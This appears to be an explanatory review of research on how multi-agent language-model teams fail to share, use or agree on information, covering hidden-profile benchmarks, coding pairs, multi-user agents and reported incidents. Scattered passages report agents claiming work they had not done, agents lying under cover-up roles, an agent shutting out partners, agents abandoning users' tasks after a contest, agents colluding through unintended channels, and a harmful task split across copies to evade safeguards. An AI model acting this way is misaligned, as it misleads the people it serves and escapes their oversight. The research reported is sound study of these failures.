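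Each of the four agents knows the same three points for A and two points for B, so they all start out preferring A. Together, they know five points for B and only those three for A. If they begin by stating their preferences, each hears the other three agree. That looks like strong support for A, although the four opinions rest mostly on the same facts.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod reviewed the human studies in 2012. According to the summary in *Consilience* (2026), they found that groups talked about common facts much more than unique ones, and chose correctly less often than groups whose members all had every fact.

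Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a version of this experiment with language models. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. Each model played 400 episodes. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running on the other Claude models 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The 17 to 36 per cent scores are worse than chance, so these groups mostly chose the option favoured by the facts all four agents shared.

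### Facts that never come up

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one task, four agents must choose between three places to shelter. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like a poor choice. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These two facts rule out the bridge only when combined. Another pair of facts rules out the tunnel to East Town, and North Hill can still be reached by its driveway. An agent that has only one of these facts can't tell on its own how much that fact matters.

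Li and colleagues tested 15 models from four developers, with each group made up of copies of the same model. After discussion, the agents were right 30.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents given all the facts. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks.

| | Own facts, before discussion (%) | Own facts, after discussion (%) | All facts, no discussion (%) |
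|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

Discussion closed about 54 per cent of the gap for people, (38.5 − 12.5)/(60.4 − 12.5), and about 31 per cent for GPT-4.1.

To find out where the agents went wrong, Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways on a sample of 18 tasks.

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
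| Ordinary | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Agents exchange facts and objections for two rounds, then vote | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Every agent states all its facts at the start | 92.6 | 98.2 |

Once all the facts had been shared, both models nearly always chose correctly, so they could use the facts but had failed to mention them. The exact gains are less certain because the sample or the set-up may have been unusually hard. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 17.3 per cent here, compared with 55 per cent on the full set of tasks.

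The remedy in the third row is the most practical, because agents don't have to recite everything they know. Each agent states one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives a reason why the current favourite might be wrong. Asking agents to be open worked less well. On the three original tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information raised their accuracy from 23.3 to 46.7 per cent, and telling them only that their information differed raised it to 36.7 per cent. Accuracy fell to 13.3 per cent when the discussion went from 15 rounds to 20.

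Instructing one agent in four to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49.2 per cent but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent. An agent told to disagree may break up a correct consensus as well as a false one.

### Facts that arrive and go unused

Unlike agents in HiddenBench, who don't know that their information differs, those in *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) know from the start that each has only part of the data. *Silo-Bench* gave 30 computing tasks, such as finding the largest number in a divided list, to groups of between 2 and 100 copies of the same model. Across 1,620 runs, the average success rate was 36.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9 for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2 for Qwen3-Next-80B.

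Dividing the data caused much of the difficulty. On the hardest kind of task, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80 per cent of the time when one agent had all the data for a two-agent problem, and 41 per cent when two agents had half each. When one agent had all the data for a 50-agent problem, it succeeded 26.7 per cent of the time, while 50 agents with the data divided among them never succeeded.

Liu and colleagues then classified the failures in about 300 runs, of which 153 had succeeded. Some runs failed in more than one way.

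- In 112 runs, an agent submitted an answer before it had heard from enough others. One agent stopped after contacting 28 of 100.
- In 90 runs, the agents submitted different answers.
- In 86 runs, an agent had received all the data and still calculated the wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents exchange data well but fail when they have to combine it. Their counts only partly support this, because the most common failure was stopping too early, and an agent that stops after hearing from 28 partners doesn't have all the data it needs to combine. The 86 calculation errors are clearer cases of agents failing to use facts they had. Almost no such failures occurred in HiddenBench, probably because choosing between a few options is easier than sorting a long list.

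In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) separate these failures more carefully. They ask whether the kind of message can carry enough information, whether the sender picks the relevant fact, and whether the receiver uses it correctly.

The first example shows that a message can be honest and accurate but useless. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Each connector is equally likely in both cases, and the order and the delivery are independent. Both agents therefore give a probability of one half that the order and the delivery match, whichever connectors were ordered and delivered. They agree, which is all that Aumann's theorem guarantees, but they still don't know whether the delivery is right. They could have found out by telling each other the names of the connectors instead of the probabilities.

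Chu and Shen measure what such reports lose as

H(Y | reports) − H(Y | facts),

where Y is the answer and H is the uncertainty that remains about it. Here the reports leave one full bit of uncertainty and the facts leave none, so the loss is one bit, the whole answer.

Agents can pool their evidence by sharing only probabilities when each has independent evidence about the same thing. Suppose a machine has a 50 per cent chance of being faulty, and three agents each read a different sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time. Two sensors show a fault and one doesn't, so the agents report probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3. Multiplying the odds gives 7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3, or a probability of 0.7, which is what someone who had seen all three sensors would calculate.

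In tests with product specifications, agents that exchanged probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right, even with the best method of combining them. When a program passed on the specifications instead, the model got all 60 right. An agent that says only "I prefer supplier A" similarly leaves out facts, such as that supplier B accepts returns.

If the receiver first says what it needs, the sender can pick the right fact more easily. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, one agent had an error code and its partner had a manual. With a limit of 64 tokens, pairs of Qwen3.5-27B agents answered all 100 cases when the first agent sent the code and its partner replied with the matching entry. They answered 74 when the partner had to send entries without knowing the code. Writing the manual more compactly removed the advantage of asking first for manuals of up to 64 entries.

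With 1,024 entries and a larger message limit, the reader received the whole manual but still got 3 of 25 cases wrong. It made no mistakes on the same messages when Chu and Shen let it reason for longer.

### When one informant lies

The remedies so far encourage agents to listen to a colleague who knows something unusual, which can be dangerous if the colleague is lying. In a companion test, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which route to take. Four scripted scouts sent reports on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but because the reports overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

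As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in the route task fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85. Newer models generally did better. Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies, one that trusts every report and one that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it.

Making agents more trusting would help in the hidden-profile task and hurt here. Suppose an agent accepts a report that comes from only one source with probability t. If the report is true, the agent is right with probability t, and if it is a lie, with probability 1 − t. When half of such reports are lies, its accuracy is

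½t + ½(1 − t) = ½,

whatever the value of t. To do better, the agent needs some reason to treat the two kinds of report differently.

One such reason is contradiction. The lying scout's reports conflict with what other scouts saw. "B accepts returns" may change the other three agents' decision, but it doesn't conflict with anything they know. An agent could therefore accept a lone fact that is consistent with the other facts and check one that isn't. This would not catch a lie about something only the liar can see. People rely on reputations and courts to deal with such lies, and Anthropic points out that agents have no equivalent yet.

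A warning can sometimes make agents less credulous. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, had three copies of a model debate a question after some of them had read a false passage. None of the agents was trying to deceive. A one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points when the agents voted, and did not significantly lower it when the passage was true. The questions concerned common sense, general knowledge and morals, so the agents could compare the passage with what they had learned in training, which they could not do with a false entry in a private price list.

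When one of the three agents was misinformed, the debate did no better than a majority vote among agents that never talked. When two or all three were misinformed, it did up to 24 points better for two of the three models.

Agents can check a contradiction only if they see it. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compared shared memories that return one winning fact with ones that return all the conflicting facts. Returning all of them raised the F1 score by 0.34 and cut the number of planted falsehoods that succeeded from 22 to 7 out of 122.

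### Two agents in one house

*Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) directly measured whether talking makes two agents' pictures of the world more alike. Two copies of one model, one controlling a robot and the other a humanoid, had to find and move household objects in a simulated house. They started in different rooms, and each kept a private map of the rooms, furniture and objects it had seen.

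If V₀ and V₁ are the sets of things on the two maps, the overlap between them is

|V₀ ∩ V₁| / |V₀ ∪ V₁|,

the share of all the things on either map that appear on both. Suppose the robot has seen six things and the humanoid five, with three in common. That makes eight different things, and the overlap is 3/8, or 0.38. A second measure, belief overlap, adds to each agent's set whatever its partner has mentioned. If the robot mentions two things that only it has seen, the belief overlap rises to 5/8, or 0.63. If it mentions two things that neither has seen, the humanoid's set gains two items that the robot's lacks, and the overlap falls to 3/10.

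The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last row takes the overlap in what the agents had seen and adds the reported effect of messages about real, observed things.

| | No messages | A message costs a turn | Messages are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed (%) | 70.6 | 52.9 | 41.2 |
| Joint decisions where both chose the same action (%) | 94.1 | 1.5 | 22.4 |
| Overlap in what the agents had seen | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
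| Belief overlap | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Belief overlap without things neither had seen | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Talking nearly eliminated duplicate work, but the agents completed fewer tasks. They also had seen fewer of the same things, which is not a concern, since agents that divide up a house don't both visit every room. The problem was that about two thirds of the things mentioned in their messages were things neither agent had seen. The sender had invented them or assumed from the instructions that they were there.

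In one episode, the agents had to move a kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entryway and then put them on a chair in the dining room. The robot announced at once that it had moved the kettle. The humanoid had just reported that it couldn't find the kettle, but confirmed that this step was complete. When the robot later wrote that it didn't know where the kettle was, the humanoid corrected it. They gave up on the other two objects, and the humanoid announced that it was placing the kettle on a chair, although neither agent had found it. The agents achieved none of the goals in this task with messages, compared with 83 per cent without them.

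This episode also shows a weakness in the measure. Belief overlap counts an invented object as a belief of the receiver but not of the sender, so it falls even when both agents go on to plan around that object. Here the two agents shared a false belief about the kettle. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that the agents' beliefs about the house grew inaccurate than that the agents came to disagree with each other.

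Success also fell with the two other models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. All three are old, and newer models may invent less. The reported completion rates don't correspond to whole numbers of episodes out of the 80 that Dongre and Hakkani-Tür compared, so the exact sample is unclear.

### Facts learned in training

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that pairs agents with different training cutoffs and tracks how they settle a conflict. Giving copies of one model different documents only approximates this, because the copies still share their defaults and each can quote its document. A model usually can't identify which text it learned a fact from in training, and it may be unable to tell what its partner's training left out.

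In the closest experiment, *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three agents write short programs together. In some runs they edited one agent's weights so that, for example, it would name `distinct()` instead of `set()` as the Python function for removing duplicates. The teams' success rate hardly changed. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 71.5 per cent before the edit and 71.0 to 71.3 per cent after, depending on the editing method.

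Ju and colleagues found that the teams became slightly more likely to write programs that avoided the disputed function. But about 62 per cent of the Qwen teams' programs already avoided it before the edit, so in most cases the conflict may never have mattered. A programmer can often remove duplicates another way, but a purchasing agent has to decide what a unit is before it can fill an order for 500 units.

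Separately trained models bring different knowledge to a discussion, but the discussion can lead them to abandon correct answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with having each agent correct its own answers. In teams that combined Qwen and Llama models, debate on a hard general-knowledge test reduced the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly from 74.7 to 65.0 per cent. Self-correction raised it to 81.3 per cent. In most of the mixed teams, agents must have been persuaded to give up a right answer more often than to adopt one.

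Pressure from a majority can have this effect. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" After the model had answered correctly, three scripted partners all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The share of agents that gave in ranged from 8 per cent for Qwen3.5-4B to 90 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

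Ni and Zou then examined the models' internal activity while the models answered. In three of the four models, agents that gave in still represented Spain, the original country, more strongly than an unrelated country, although nobody had mentioned Spain. This resembles Stalnaker's distinction between believing something and accepting it for the sake of the conversation, though Ni and Zou don't call it a belief. An agent that says it agrees may go back to its own facts in the next task.

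Agents also tend to follow written evidence over their training, whether or not the evidence is correct. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), agents debated questions using a supplied passage that could conflict with what they had learned in training. Between the first and fifth rounds of debate, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70 to 96 per cent when the passage was correct, and fell from 57 to 45 per cent when the researchers had altered it.

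Giving agents different models may add less separate knowledge than giving them different documents. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) reports that agents with the same context changed their chosen option in only about 4 to 5 per cent of turns, whether they ran on one model or on several. The questions were about opinions, so the result may not hold for facts. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) reports that discussion helps forecasting little when all the agents have the same evidence.

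Agents can look up recent events, but they have to suspect that their information is out of date before they will search. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, a *Wired* journalist asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT, running on a model with a cutoff of September 2024, answered "That didn't happen." Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Perplexity also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's assistant did not. Two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Its first answer was so emphatic that another agent judging by confidence would have believed it.

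## Records of coordination failures in agent teams and deployed systems

Researchers usually design experiments to look for failures they already have in mind. Logs of agent teams at work can show failures that nobody was looking for, but they often leave the cause unclear. The agents may have meant different things by a word, missed a fact, or pursued conflicting goals. Many breakdowns are also plain engineering faults, such as a program that retries forever.

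### Logs from early agent frameworks

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified the failures in 1,642 traces (step-by-step records of runs). The traces came from seven frameworks, programs that organise several agents into a team, for example to write software or solve mathematics problems. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. The six misalignment modes account for about 32 per cent of the failures.

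| Mode | What happens | Share of all failures (%) | Likely kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one action and takes another | 13.2 | One agent's own error |
| Task derailment | An agent drifts away from the task | 7.4 | One agent's own error |
| Failure to ask for clarification | An agent has unclear or incomplete information and goes ahead anyway | 6.8 | Reference or a missing fact |
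| Conversation reset | The dialogue starts again for no good reason and loses its progress | 2.2 | Engineering |
| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9 | An unused fact |
| Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something that another needs | 0.9 | A missing fact |

The two most common failure modes can occur with a single agent. Together with the resets, they account for more than 90 per cent of the failures, and only some of the rest could involve a misread word.

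In one trace, two agents did take the same word, "username", to refer to different things. A supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address as the username. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it didn't tell the supervisor, and the login failed. MAST has no failure mode for a misread term, so a labeller has to file such a case under withheld information or a failure to ask for clarification.

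The shares are also a poor guide to current agents because the teams ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. A language model assigned most of the labels. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier version of MAST, based on just over 200 traces, in which misalignment between agents made up 37 per cent of failures.

### Pairs of coding agents

Software is a good place to look for misunderstandings because tests show whether two agents' work fits together. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent had to add one feature in its own copy of the code, and the two features were compatible but affected the same parts of it. The agents could send each other messages but couldn't see each other's work. A program then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features.

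When two copies of the same model divided the work of adding two features, they succeeded about 30 per cent less often than a single agent assigned both, on average over five models. Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in 25 per cent of tasks, about half as often as one agent. In a small test, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 30.0 per cent with four.

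Messages helped most of the models avoid conflicting edits. When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4 per cent of runs had a conflict, compared with 51.5 per cent otherwise. But messages didn't significantly raise the success rate. In one failed run, the agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed which parameter values their code should use. Similarly, in the order for 500 units, the agents agreed on the number but not on what was being counted.

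Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand to find the causes:

- In 21 runs, an agent had heard its partner's plan but went on as if the partner's code would not exist.
- In 16, an agent did not do what it had promised.
- In 13, the agents failed to exchange something they needed, for example because one never answered the other's question.

The first cause is an unused fact, and the second resembles the abandoned agreements in the resource game. Only the third could include a misread term, and it also includes silence. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the exact line that defines a function's name and inputs, so that the partner has something to check. In some of the successful runs, one agent described two complete plans and let the other choose.

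Newer models still have this difficulty. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote 155 pairs of requests, as if two developers, unaware of each other, had each asked their own agent for a change. In complementary tasks, the two changes must work together. In contradictory tasks, both changes need the same piece of code, but a careful programmer could still satisfy both requests. The table compares one agent given both requests with two agents unaware of each other.

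| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8, one agent (%) | Claude Opus 4.8, two agents (%) | Open-weight models, one agent (%) | Open-weight models, two agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | 86 | 57 | 72 | 53 |
| Contradictory | 62 | 16 | 60 | 19 |

In a simplified example of a complementary task, one agent writes a function that returns a list, and the other writes code that expects a dictionary, a set of labelled entries. The changes merge without warning, but the program fails. In a contradictory example, one agent uses a function's second input to choose which fields to show, while the other uses it to switch on a compact layout. Each version works alone, but after the merge the second input has two meanings, as "unit" does in the two catalogues. The two agents run on the same model, so the difference comes from their instructions.

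Telling an agent that it had a partner made no significant difference, and a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually wrote about the right topics, but they read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Mediratta and colleagues kept only those tasks in which simply merging two correct solutions would fail, so the low scores on contradictory tasks don't measure how often agents conflict in ordinary projects.

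### Teams of copies

Copies of the same model can also cause confusion by choosing the same name. In a test by Anthropic, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time to build a game together, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". The chance that two agents picked at random from the 30 both chose that name is (18 × 17)/(30 × 29), or 35 per cent. A message about "the mvp-game-loop branch" might then not make clear whose work it meant. Identical training made this small failure of reference more likely. Agents from different developers would probably choose the same name less often, and Anthropic expects more variety from them in real use.

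Similar habits caused a more wasteful problem when agents shared a queue for computing jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they all sent requests as fast as they could. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. The agents failed because they had no rule for taking turns, not because they misread anything. A limit on requests would have protected the queue.

Anthropic later had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. With 80 agents, teams on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) but completed few of them. Many of the changes conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both merged its work and shared files to a large extent. None of the games was any good. The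 merge counts don't show whether the agents misunderstood one another, and an agent that keeps to its own files needs little common ground with the others.

In another experiment, modelled on behaviour Anthropic had seen in deployment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing the others' instructions. Each agent found that something kept undoing its work, and soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose.

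The agents understood the word "program" in the same way and were working on the same one, but they did not know that their partners had conflicting instructions. In the runs that ended in a truce, they worked this out and realised that the others were not hostile. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent had first shut the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement.

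The missing fact explains the suspicion, but learning it did not remove the conflict, because the program could be in only one language. Some agents asked a person to decide. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. Agents acting for different firms would often have no right to give up a task this way.

Teams of copies do better when the agents depend less on one another or can quickly see whether an idea works. Forty-five Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in open-source software, while separate agents found 21 using about a quarter as much computing. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the code the separate agents had been told to search, and within that code the two methods were about equally efficient.

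In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) report that a team of agents that could communicate did as well on a set of unfamiliar puzzles as four times as many agents working alone. They warn that this advantage can disappear when computing power is short or there is no clear measure of progress.

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on ordinary software projects, using two of the newest models, GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four comparisons showed a significant difference in score.

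### Agents that serve different users

In most of these teams, every agent worked on the same project. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each serve a different user but draw on the same limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated environments and tested five models. Each team appears to have run on a single model. The table shows how close Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order, came to the best possible outcome for the group.

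| Environment | What the users share | One agent serves everyone (%) | Each user has an agent, and the agents can talk (%) | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | An overnight budget for using AI models | 64 and 32 | 30 and 12 | A lead agent that ranks jobs by value |
| Merge queue | Machines that test code before a release | 92 and 93 | 81 and 78 | Telling agents the order of priority |
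| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | 84.3 and 74.2 | 70.5 and 65.3 | Explicit booking rules |
| Personal assistant | A group food order or a booking | About twice the teams' rate | About half | Making agents read their messages before they order |

The first two remedies deal with goals. Agents in the API key environment knew what their own jobs were for, but nobody had decided whose jobs mattered most. Larger teams also had more agents that never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. With a lead agent that ranked the jobs by value, teams outperformed the single agent in groups of four and eight users. In the merge queue, agents did not need a lead if they knew the release manager's priorities, although Sonnet 5 agents also had to be told to drop the last item.

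In the clinic, each patient's agent had to find an urgent appointment by moving a routine patient and rebooking them. In half of the scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over two to five calls. When Opus 5 teams failed such a patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80 per cent of cases, and the booking agent had them in 57 per cent. These teams often had the information and still booked a later day. Sonnet 5 teams lacked the information more often, as at least one agent had all the facts in only 47 per cent of their failures.

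The strongest set of booking rules raised success to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5. One rule relevant to reference required agents to act on news phoned in by a patient's relative and to look for the patient's record under the caller's family name. Replacing this rule with a different one lowered Sonnet 5's success to 82.9 per cent. Some of the gain may have come from finding the right person's record and some from acting on the news, but the test doesn't separate the two effects.

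In the clinic, Opus 5's agents had a success rate of 81.0 per cent when they could not message each other, compared with 69.5 per cent on the same runs when they could. Even without messages, each agent could look up what the others had written in the patients' shared notes.

In the personal assistant environment, one user makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the outcome depends on whether the group's order respects it. Paliskara and colleagues report that more of the failed orders succeeded when the agent had to read its messages before ordering than when the orders were rerun unchanged. This fix gives the agent information it had missed, but it would not help if two agents had read the same message and interpreted it differently. Paliskara and colleagues are releasing three of the environments as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

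### Agents that work for different organisations

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) contains the records closest to the purchasing example. It covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents acting for different people or firms handled legal work, customer records, sales and contract negotiations. Each agent had its own private documents and could reach the others only by message. The agents ran on Claude, GPT and Grok models, and some runs mixed models from different developers.

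Several failures began with a document that an agent believed to be missing. In one run, the assignment mentioned "attached" extracts from a town's planning rules. The lead agent found none in its folder and wrote that the extracts "were not furnished". The only other agent had them, but the lead never asked. The lead seems to have read "attached" as "in my folder", although the extracts were attached to the assignment as a whole. In another run, the lead noticed that it had only four of eight attached documents and asked a colleague whether it had the others. We could call the first case a misread word or a missing fact about who held the extracts, but in either case asking the other agent would have settled it.

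Another dispute, over a $428 order, involved conflicting identifiers, but it was caused by a conflict of interest and an unchecked claim rather than a failure of reference. The buyer's agent gave one tracking number and the seller's agent gave another. The seller's agent was playing a role that involved a cover-up, and it told the payment platform's agent that the postcode in its record matched the order when it did not. The platform's agent noticed the conflicting tracking numbers but believed the claim about the postcode, and held the money instead of refunding the buyer. All three agents ran on the same model.

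A computer security scenario had the same pattern. An analyst's evidence pointed to one server, but the lead agent had isolated another whose name differed by a single digit. The analyst objected, but the lead, which was also covering something up, refused to change the target. The analyst's final report named the right server in the text but the wrong one in the field for the isolated server. A person who saw only that field might have taken this for a typing error.

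Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. In one run, the only agent with web access concluded that it had none because one of its tools had refused a request. It told its partner this, and the team failed to answer a question that a different tool could have answered. In the same position, an agent on another developer's software tried a second tool and found the answer. In this case, the products differed in their default response to a refusal, not in what they took words to mean.

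Some agents did confirm terms well. In one negotiation between two Claude agents, the buyer's agent wrote out the contract it intended to file, with the start and end dates, a monthly commitment of 7,900 dollars, and a 12 per cent discount on all billed usage. It asked the seller's agent to object to any difference before either of them filed. This let the seller's agent check both the percentage and what it applied to.

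These scenarios show what can go wrong, but not how often. Automated tools assigned most of the labels, although people checked the most important ones. Shekkizhar and colleagues ran each developer's models in software suited to those models, so a difference between two agents may come from the model or the software.

### Live deployments and reported incidents

Accounts of agents in real use contain less about misunderstanding. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from production systems, all of them engineering faults such as endless loops, unlimited retries and overspent budgets. But the catalogue comes from work on controlling what agents spend, so we would expect it to include expensive loops and omit misunderstandings, such as a misread unit in an order.

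*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) describes six agents that spent two weeks on a live chat server with their own email accounts and persistent memory. Twenty researchers interacted with them, some making ordinary requests and others looking for weaknesses. The main results are ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behaviour. The setting was closer to everyday use than a benchmark, but the study was designed to find security problems, so it may have missed disagreements about a word's meaning that didn't cause any.

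The most serious incidents involve agents that coordinated when they should not have. Anderson discusses three in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation. In two, agents from one developer worked together through channels that nobody had intended for that purpose. In the third, a hacking group divided a harmful task among copies of one model so that each part looked harmless. The agents had little trouble understanding one another, and the failures concerned goals and safeguards.

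According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a central agent that hands out tasks (an orchestrator) made them more willing to defer to other agents. If so, this training could make an agent less likely to question what a partner means by "unit". Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Why misread terms seldom appear in the records

There seems to be no published record of two agents from different developers misreading a term in commercial use. The lack of records is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because companies mostly report incidents that are serious or that outsiders have already noticed. A supplier that sends twelve times as many brackets as the customer ordered can collect the extra boxes and correct the invoice without telling anyone else. Most research teams have studied copies of one model, so their results leave out the effect of separate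 training.

A misread term is also hard to find in a transcript. The two logs of the order for 500 units match, so a labeller would need both catalogues or a count of what arrived to find the mistake.

Shekkizhar and colleagues could look at every agent's private documents because they had written the scenarios. A firm investigating a real order usually has only its own documents, and its supplier may refuse to share the price list. The investigation would be much easier if each agent recorded how it interpreted the quantity when it accepted the order, for example "500 units, read as 500 single parts". Comparing the two agents' notes would reveal a difference even if the supplier shipped that item one to a box, so that both readings gave the same number of parts.
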